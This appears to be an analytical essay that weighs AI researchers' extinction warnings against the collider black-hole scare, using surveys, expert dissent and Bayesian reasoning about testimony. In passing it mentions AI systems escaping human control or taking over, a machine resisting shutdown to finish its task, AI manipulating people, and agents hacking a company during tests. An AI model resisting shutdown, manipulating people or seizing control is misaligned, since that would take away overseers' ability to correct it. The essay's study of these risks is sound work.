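| Two self-described AI optimists | About 1% | A catastrophic AI takeover |

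In 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go really, really badly at 25%. People quote this figure more often than any other from the head of a laboratory, but it is also the vaguest. Things could go that badly without human extinction, so his figure is not directly comparable with Hinton's 10–20%.

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". His estimate is an honest report of how worried he is, but he did not calculate it from anything, whereas the physicists at CERN calculated their limit of 2 in 100 million for RHIC. CERN's number was also an upper limit, while an AI researcher who says 10% is giving a best guess. Even so, the optimists' 1% is 500,000 times the limit for RHIC.

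Hubinger gave his estimate in September 2026 in support of Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post had appeared the day before. Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and left two months before his shares would have vested (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

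Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of what Coxon wrote. His central claim was that his colleagues sincerely fear extinction, and he added that executives who sound measured in the press admit this fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they kept racing because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. He thought the work was inadequate given the pressure on it, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving the models might be necessary.

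Coxon thus reported what insiders believe but wrote little in his post about why they might be right. Others soon corroborated him. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without better ways to align it, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die".

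Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. His reply matters most for the comparison with colliders because his job is the nearest equivalent at Anthropic to that of John Ellis, who led CERN's safety review. Ellis called the review's result a foregone conclusion, while Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies at more than one in ten. Hubinger wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. He also wrote that the risk from present models is low, but that he worries about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

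### The insiders who disagree

Yann LeCun is as much an insider as anyone who signed these warnings. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he started his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Like Hinton, he thinks any estimate of the odds is a guess, but he considers the danger "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

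The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* sets out his two technical reasons. He holds that language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, don't understand the world, and that intelligence does not give a machine a desire to dominate. He also blames people for the recent incidents. When OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, he said, they were doing what their operators had asked, in closed test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such failures "totally preventable".

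LeCun and Hubinger disagree less about today's models than their language suggests, since Hubinger also rates the present risk as low. They differ over what comes next. If language models are a dead end, as LeCun believes, automating research on them will not lead to superintelligence. His point about domination is weaker because it does not answer Russell's example of a machine that resists being switched off only so that it can finish its task. Even if an accident could have been prevented, companies will not necessarily prevent the next one, and LeCun himself says that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

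Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who once founded a machine-learning company, has criticised AI companies for years for exaggerating what their systems can do. In his first reaction to Coxon, quoted by Talking Points Memo, he said that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon but offered a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on the thinking at OpenAI and Anthropic. Talking Points Memo took him to mean that the danger itself was not implausible, but Marcus said only that Coxon's account of his colleagues' thinking was plausible.

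Marcus stated his view more plainly in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but does not believe that machines are trying to take over or will try soon. Even if they did, he argues, someone would have to explain how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone, and he has never seen anyone do this with "nuance and sophistication". The best attempt he knows of is in a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but he found its explanation unconvincing.

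It is fair to ask how AI would cause a catastrophe. Rainer Plaga described exactly how his black hole would heat the Earth, so Giddings and Mangano could check his account for mistakes. Yudkowsky's usual answer is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess master without knowing which moves the master will play. That argument works if the machine is that superior and if the real world gives it as many ways to win as a chessboard gives a master, which Marcus doubts.

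The fullest argument from working AI researchers came in 2023, in reply to the one-sentence statement. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, calls extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", though not impossible. Three of the four work at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and the fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google.

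One species drives another to extinction, they argue, by competing for the same resources, hunting it or ruining its environment. They say AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply it with electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without people only after mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation all ran without human workers. It could kill on a large scale only if someone had given it control of weapons of mass destruction. They call these steps checkpoints, at which people would see the danger growing and could stop it. Meanwhile, they want governments to prioritize existing harms, such as surveillance and disinformation.

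Checkpoints help only if people have time to act at them, and Chan and colleagues fear they won't. "Once an intelligence explosion begins," they write, "the window for action may close." But the explosion they describe takes place mainly in software, and better software would not let machines build mines and power stations in a few weeks. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI system could do irreversible harm while it still needed people, perhaps by manipulating them into helping it. Richards and colleagues considered this and answered that teaching people to resist the manipulation that exists now is more useful than guessing at a superintelligence's tactics. That priority is sensible, but it gives no reason to think a superintelligence's manipulation would fail.

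They also suspected that most AI researchers do not really believe in the danger, since researchers who did would want to stop all work on AI. Coxon's testimony counts against this inference, at least at Anthropic. He described people there who believe in the danger but keep working because they expect their rivals to be more reckless.

### Where the worry came from

The common reply's contrast between outsiders and insiders is less clear over a longer period. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, was already voicing the worry in 1951, before AI research had a name. He assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." He had no such machine to study and did not say that it would kill anyone, so his remark doesn't establish that the worry is correct.

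In the early decades of this century, many of the best-known people warning of an AI catastrophe came from outside the field. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on decision theory, argues that a powerful AI built with current techniques would be "roughly certain to kill everybody". Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, popularized the idea with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the same year Stephen Hawking asked in an article for the *Independent* whether people were taking AI seriously enough. One of his co-authors was Russell, an AI researcher who raised the alarm earlier than most of his colleagues. Another was the physicist Frank Wilczek, an outsider to AI who had earlier reassured the public about colliders, in his own field, when he answered Walter Wagner's letter about RHIC.

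Most AI researchers did not listen to warnings of catastrophe. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 essay for *New Scientist*, Krueger recalls that he knew the arguments for danger when he entered the field and assumed that its researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. AI had disappointed its promoters several times, so by 2012 most researchers had narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, Krueger writes, researchers were "too quick to dismiss outsiders as ignorant", though many researchers did not know the arguments themselves.

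Krueger shares the worry, and he is only one witness. If he is right, the AI field treated its outsiders very differently from how physicists treated theirs. Hermann Nicolai read Otto Rössler's paper and found the mistake in it, whereas by Krueger's account most AI researchers rejected Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns without checking the arguments in this way. The *Noema* essay did some of that checking in 2023, after prominent insiders had already begun raising the same concerns.

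The collider fears grew out of physicists' own ideas and then spread to outsiders, whereas outsiders did much to develop and spread the fear of AI before eminent AI researchers accepted it. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

This order of events weakens the reply as a general rule. In 2014 a sceptic could have dismissed the AI alarm on the same grounds as Wagner's, because it came mostly from philosophers and physicists. Two of the field's most honoured researchers, Hinton and Bengio, have since joined the alarm. They may yet be wrong, but no one could have established that from the backgrounds of the people who first raised it. Hinton and Bengio are better placed than Bostrom was to judge whether the arguments fit real systems, but their support is less independent than it looks,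 because outsiders had been publicising the main arguments for years before the two spoke up.

### A divided field

The closest thing AI has to the CERN reviewers' verdict is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. According to Axios, the 2026 edition concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. That is reassuring about current chatbots, but it doesn't rule out the danger Hubinger describes, which would come from systems that do not exist yet. CERN's reviewers, by contrast, assessed the machine that was about to start.

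People who make the common reply are right that some of AI's most eminent researchers warn of catastrophe, but those researchers don't speak for the whole field. Of the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fear a catastrophe and Yann LeCun does not. AI's leading researchers are divided, whereas physics' official bodies agreed about collider safety.

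## How many AI researchers share the worry?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are three of many thousands of AI researchers, most of whom have never signed an open letter. Surveys are the most direct way to test both the common reply that a large share of researchers are worried and Chris Manning's claim that a quiet majority are not.

Two of the largest surveys appear to disagree. In one, about half of the researchers put the chance of extinction, or something about as bad, at 10% or more. In the other, about 3% of researchers mentioned extinction when asked what worried them most about AI.

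### Four rounds of one survey

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to every author it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues. The first surveys covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and those since 2023 have covered six venues. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions have stayed the same, so the answers can be compared over time.

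Two kinds of question mention extinction. One concerns "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents estimate the probability that its long-run effect on humanity will be extremely good, good, neutral, bad or "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, which the team added after 2016, respondents estimate the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". By 2023 this question had three versions, and each respondent got one at random. The general version has no further conditions, another counts only disasters within 100 years, and another counts only disasters that happen because people cannot control advanced AI.

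| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% (general version) |

The worry is older than today's chatbots, and researchers have always been hopeful too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the median probability was 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 20% for an extremely good one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), based on a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, found significant optimism about how human-level AI would affect society. In Grace's 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly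 half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, according to AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the newest answers, which date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, gives the main figures. The survey team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the general version of the extinction question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions, 51% gave at least 10%, and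 26% gave at least 25%.

The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania cites figures from the same round showing that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less. The middle half of the answers runs from 1% to 25%, so the respondents certainly have no common estimate, but Hanania exaggerates when he concludes that "the field can't agree on anything".

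The median answer to the general version of the question doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling makes the change look larger than it was. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more, as slightly more than half did in 2024.

### What worries researchers most

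A team at University College London (UCL) asked one open question, "What worries you most about AI?" More than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries took part, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, ranking it sixteenth. Malicious use ranked first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) was also mentioned more often than existential risk.

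The percentages add up to about 137% because one answer could touch on several topics. Some answers raised topics related to the fear of catastrophe, with 4.0% mentioning alignment and control and 1.0% mentioning people losing their power to act because of automation. Even with no overlap, these and the answers that mentioned catastrophe itself come to only 8.4%.

Karanam presents the result as a corrective to "media hype" about extinction, which is fair for readers who think AI researchers are very worried about it. But her title asks whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers "Our survey suggests not", which goes further than the survey question allows. Respondents said what worried them most, but nobody asked them how likely they thought extinction was or whether it concerned them at all.

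A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation instead, because she thinks misinformation is certain and already doing damage, while extinction is unlikely and decades away. She may also know what could be done about misinformation. If half of the UCL respondents had privately put extinction at 10% or more, only about one in fifteen of them would have had to mention extinction to produce the 3.4%.

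Grace's surveys show that researchers hold both views. In 2023, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5% or more, and more than half of respondents thought that misinformation deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. At least a third expressed that level of concern about each of the eleven dangers the survey asked about over the next 30 years. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she answers criticisms of her methods, Grace accepts that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about problems other than extinction.

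The two results are still in some tension. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. Someone who ranked dangers by expected deaths, and meant the 10% literally, would put extinction first. Most people don't rank dangers this way, so the UCL answers don't prove that the 10% is insincere. But they suggest that many researchers aren't firmly committed to the number, or are thinking of something other than everyone's death.

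### The researchers who did not reply

Most of the researchers Grace wrote to never answered, and their opinions could be very different. Suppose a surveyor writes to 100 researchers, 15 reply, and half of those 15 are worried. That makes 7.5 worried researchers. If none of the 85 who stayed silent are worried, the true share is 7.5%. If all of them are, it is 92.5%. In general, if a fraction *r* of the group replies and a fraction *p* of the repliers are worried, the true share *S* lies between these limits:

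*rp* ≤ *S* ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*)

In the 2024 round, 10% of those invited responded, and 51% of respondents gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The share of all invited researchers who would have done so could therefore be anything from about 5% to 95%. AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, so the share who would have named existential risk could be anything from 0.1% to 96%. A sceptic who rejects Grace's figures because of non-response cannot rely on the UCL survey's 3% either.

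The conclusion depends on how much the researchers who didn't reply differ from those who did. If the people who replied in 2024 were twice as likely as the others to give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, the true share of researchers who hold that view would be about 28%. For the true share to be 10%, those who replied would have to be more than nine times as likely to hold it. A twofold difference is easy to imagine, but a ninefold one would need a strong reason for worried people to answer and unworried people not to.

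When people know a survey's topic in advance, their interest in it may affect whether they take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median answer to a question adapted from Grace's was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers she surveyed in 2023. The groups also differed in other ways, the Harvard question was worded slightly differently, and two years had passed. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which interest in a danger decides who answers.

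Grace tried to prevent this by hiding the topic. Her 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and her team offered payment of about $50 and sent repeated reminders so that people without a special interest would answer too. Then she checked what bias might remain:

- **Leaving early.** About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see only three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least concerned, the median would still have been 5%.
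- **Recognition.** In 2022 she sent invitations under different names and logos, including Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The response rates hardly differed. She admits that this was not a careful experiment.
- **Background.** Her team looked up details about many of the people who had not replied. Women were about a third less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of the group. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher risks, so this bias would make the published figures too low.
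- **Prior interest.** Only 10.3% of the respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was also 5%.

The last check is the most convincing, because people who have hardly thought about the danger probably did not answer the survey out of fear of it. It rules out the suspicion that a small group of activists produced the median. But it only compares respondents with each other, so it cannot show what the majority who did not respond think.

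Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Grace knows of a few such cases. In 2024 she gave people who had not taken part a link for explaining why. Only 12 responded, and two of them mentioned the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of some 18,000 are too few to estimate how common such objections are. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who want her to do more work. She suspects that this leaves the surveys with more junior respondents. If she is right, the results underrepresent experienced researchers.

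Mitchell pointed out that the six venues do not include the main conferences on AI ethics, where many researchers might have put present harms first. Portfolio notes that the leading AI companies publish less and less at the venues from which Grace draws her list, so her surveys probably also under-represent these companies' researchers, who have the most direct knowledge of the most advanced systems.

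Interviews give some idea of what company researchers think, but they don't show how common each view is. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from the companies and universities, who were divided on the risks and on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research began to publish interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade recruited interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams were over-represented (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the series).

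Surveys of AI experts do not always over-represent those who are worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These people might expect powerful machines sooner, but it is hard to say whether that would make them more or less afraid.

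### How much the wording matters

Dietterich also objected that some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher believes. He argued that almost any answer based on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion. This is a good objection to the question about the long-run effects of such machines. It doesn't apply to the general extinction question, which is about "future AI advances", so respondents who doubt that such machines will ever exist can give a lower answer. In 2023 the median answer to both questions was 5%.

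Another problem is that researchers give inconsistent answers to related questions, as the three versions of the extinction question show on a small scale. The general version covers everything in the two narrower versions and more, so its answers should be at least as high. In 2023 its median was 5%, while one of the narrower versions had a median of 10%. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but mentioning a particular cause or date can evidently move the median as much as a year of progress in AI did.

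Forecasts of timing vary much more. In 2024 the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they answered 2098. The two events are nearly the same, and the survey team cannot fully explain the 56-year gap between the forecasts.

Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran a forecasting tournament, found the most extreme effect. They showed some people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". These people gave probabilities nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. If the median AI researcher's 5% shrank by the same factor, it would be about 1 in 20 million, close to the limit of 1 in 50 million that CERN's theorists calculated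 for RHIC. Most of the difference between AI researchers and collider physicists would then come from the form of the answer.

Grace mostly rejects this. A researcher who thinks the risk is one in a million, but feels he should enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it is very unlikely that they all meant a tiny fraction. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who had not, whereas an error in handling small numbers should shrink with thought. She adds that, as far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once. These are good reasons to think the worry is real, but weaker reasons to trust its size, since nobody has put Karger's version of the question to thousands of AI researchers.

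Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and does not claim that respondents had done such an analysis. She argues that the forecasts are useful because people used to say that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously. That belief is wrong if thousands of researchers say they do, even if their forecasts are poor.

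In the check on prior interest, people who had barely thought about the question gave the same median as everyone else. This eases the worry about who replied, but it weakens her argument, because it means that much of the evidence consists of quick guesses by people who had never studied the problem. A survey can establish that they are not confident of safety, but not that they are right.

For some purposes the exact number hardly matters, because both 5% and 10% are above the highest risk of extinction that AI Impacts found any scientist saying he might accept from a project. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he might go as high as 2% if humanity would learn the answers to all its greatest questions.

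### Who pays for the surveys

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both are part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the movement's focus on extinction. The funding raises the suspicion that AI Impacts would ask questions that produce frightening answers.

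Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias. She adds that she has written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. Her point about funding is less reassuring than she intends, since the money may be easy to find because the funders already care about the answer. But any such bias would have to enter through something specific, such as the wording, the choice of respondents or the analysis, and critics can look for it because her team has published the questions and the 2023 data. The 2016 and 2023 rounds also passed peer review at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

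Critics could exploit weaknesses in the UCL survey in the same way. AI Impacts complains that the UCL team did not explain clearly how it chose whom to ask, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. (Grace's team set aside 23% of its replies in 2024, though for a stated reason.) Both teams also had views about the danger before they counted the responses. The UCL team had to decide which topic each answer belonged to, and Karanam, who did most of this work, describes the language of existential risk as having grown out of "a niche, Silicon Valley ideology".

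### What "worried" can mean

Grace's question covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, though her results are often reported as a 10% chance of extinction alone. She warns that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers, since some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. Her wording fits the broader meaning of catastrophe, so the surveys are still relevant to the comparison with colliders.

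Other surveys use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The survey counted a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, and a single very destructive hurricane can cause a loss that large. Someone could therefore agree with all 18 judgments and still think extinction impossible.

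There is also little good evidence about what researchers think now. Grace's latest respondents answered before the hacking incidents and resignations of 2026. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Because the sample was so small, the 30.4% has a margin of error of about nine points, and a "major risk" may be much less than extinction.

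The surveys support a narrower claim than the common reply usually makes. About half of the AI researchers who answered the latest large survey gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, so this does not show that half of all AI researchers think so. Nor does it show that half are sounding the alarm, because few name extinction when asked what worries them most. Manning's quiet majority may well exist if he means researchers who work on other problems and consider them more pressing, but no survey has found a majority who are confident that AI will not end in catastrophe.

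## How much should an expert's alarm change a listener's mind?

Surveys show roughly how many AI researchers are worried, but a listener who cannot check their reasons still has to decide how much weight to give their worry. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied a general form of this problem, in which two experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which to believe. She has no time to become an expert, so she can only judge the experts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use.

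### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Colliders | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments each side gives | Physicists found mistakes in the main calculations that predicted danger | Neither side can settle the matter by calculation |
| Agreement among other experts | Official bodies agreed that the machines were safe | Researchers are divided |
| Credentials | Particle physicists had better ones on this subject than their critics | Both sides include Turing Award winners |
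| Interests and biases | The physicists wanted their machines to run | Companies could gain from alarm or from reassurance |
| Track record | RHIC had run safely for eight years before the LHC started | Nobody has a record of forecasting what machines more capable than people will do |

The collider case is easy to judge by these five standards, because all of them except the physicists' interests favour the physicists over the people who feared the colliders. On AI, a novice can't get a clear answer from any of the five.

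Although the list separates credentials from agreement, Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because a degree or a prize shows that established experts approved of someone's work. A listener can therefore learn from Hinton's Turing Award what computer scientists think of his research on neural networks, but very little about what they think of his forecasts. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gives another reason for caution, because many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Those who knew these ideas least were also the least worried. Ignorance may explain their calm, but worried people may also be more likely to read about safety.

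An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because everyone the novice might consult has it too.

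Alvin Goldman thinks that a track record may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse of the Sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can tell that she is an expert without learning any astronomy. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to credit a correct prediction. Listeners can partly substitute scientists' track records in warning about smaller disasters.

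### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is simplest with odds, in which a 1% chance is 1 to 99:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener starts by giving AI catastrophe a 1% chance. She thinks that widespread alarm among insiders has a probability of 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it is not. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so her new odds are:

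1/99 × 4 = 4/99

Odds of 4 to 99 are 4 chances in 103, or about 3.9%. Her estimate has almost quadrupled, though she still thinks catastrophe very unlikely.

The table adds two variations. In one, hype makes alarm common even if AI is safe. In the other, experts reject the danger almost unanimously, as physicists did with the colliders.

| What the listener learns | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her 1% becomes |
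|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders are widely alarmed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Insiders are widely alarmed, but hype is common | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| Experts almost unanimously reject the danger | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.06% |

If hype explains that much of the alarm, the alarm raises her estimate of the danger by only a third. That makes the strong claim, that insiders' concern is positive evidence of danger, much weaker. The weak claim, that colliders are a poor precedent for dismissing the concern, holds up much better, even if a sceptic proves that AI companies exaggerate. Without hype, her odds after hearing the insiders' alarm are 72 times what they would be if experts had almost unanimously rejected the danger, and with hype they are still 24 times as high.

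The same kind of doubt applies to reassurance. John Ellis called CERN's safety review a foregone conclusion. If physicists would often have found the machine safe whatever the facts, their verdict is weaker evidence. Suppose they would have rejected the danger with probability 0.45, instead of 0.05, even if it had been real. The ratio is then 0.45 / 0.9, or one half, and the listener's 1% falls only to 0.5%.

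The example counts the alarm in the AI case but leaves out the people who disagree. If Hinton's warning doubles a listener's odds of catastrophe and LeCun's lack of concern halves them, the odds end up where they started. The listener has learned that the field is split, but it is hard to say whether a split is more likely if the danger is real. Experts usually agree in either case: doctors agree that witches' curses are harmless, and climate scientists agree that carbon dioxide emissions are harmful. Because a split is unusual whether or not the danger is real, it is some evidence against confidence on either side.

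Her starting probability also matters. A ratio of 4 takes someone who began at 10% to about 31%, and someone who began at one in a million to about four in a million. Two people can therefore agree on how much weight the experts' alarm deserves and still disagree about whether to worry.

### Why one objector tells us so little

Almost any large project will have some outsider who thinks it will end in disaster. Millions of people could object, and only one of them has to file a lawsuit. If the probability that someone sues is 0.99 when a project is dangerous and 0.98 when it is safe, the likelihood ratio is 1.01. A listener who thought the project had a 1% chance of being dangerous should raise that estimate to only about 1.01%.

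Tony Rothman's experience gives some idea of how many such people there are. He writes in Scientific American's *Apocalypsis du Jour, Amnesia Forever!* that whenever he publishes an essay on science, a dozen or two "messiahs" send him their own theories. When he forwarded these to the other senders and suggested that they sort things out among themselves, each insisted that only his own theory was right. One nearly crossed the Atlantic to make Rothman read his work. These people were promoting theories rather than objecting to a particular machine, but Rothman thought the people who warned of collider black holes were much the same.

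Walter Wagner's lawsuits should not have made anyone more afraid of the LHC, because someone like him was likely to sue whether or not the collider was dangerous. For the same reason, his being wrong is almost no evidence about whether insiders are wrong about AI. A sceptic could list a hundred similar cases without changing this, since alarm was nearly certain to occur in all of them.

This applies only to the fact that someone has objected. An outsider may also have a good argument, which is separate evidence. Particle physicists learned nothing from the fact that Rainer Plaga was worried, but they had to check his calculation. Similarly, a listener in 2014 could reasonably have ignored the news that the philosopher Nick Bostrom feared AI and still have learned something from his book.

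### Ten warnings or one?

Suppose ten experts warn of a danger and each warning, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the ten reached their views independently, the ratios multiply:

2¹⁰ = 1,024

Suppose an expert is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real as if it isn't. If ten such experts raise it independently, a listener who had put the danger at 1% should raise her estimate to about 91%. But if nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, she should raise it only to about 2%. It is therefore more important to know how the experts came to agree than how many there are.

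Goldman makes the point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let *H* be the claim that the danger is real, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts' each asserting it. The likelihood ratio for the pair is:

P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not *H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

The first bracket is how much the first expert's view counts for alone, and the second is what the second expert adds. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether *H* is true or false, so the second bracket is 1/1 and he adds nothing. A less devoted follower who agrees 80% of the time, whether *H* is true or false, also adds nothing, because 0.8/0.8 is also one. The second expert adds something only if she is more likely to agree when *H* is true than when it is false. That can happen if she has her own evidence, or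 if she examined the first expert's reasons and was ready to reject them.

People who have never met can also hold opinions that aren't independent. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines that millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, while one woman, Dawn, goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Barnett argues that if the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, it is equally likely to be either. The millions count as only one opinion, because anyone who knew one strut-watcher's answer could have predicted all the others.

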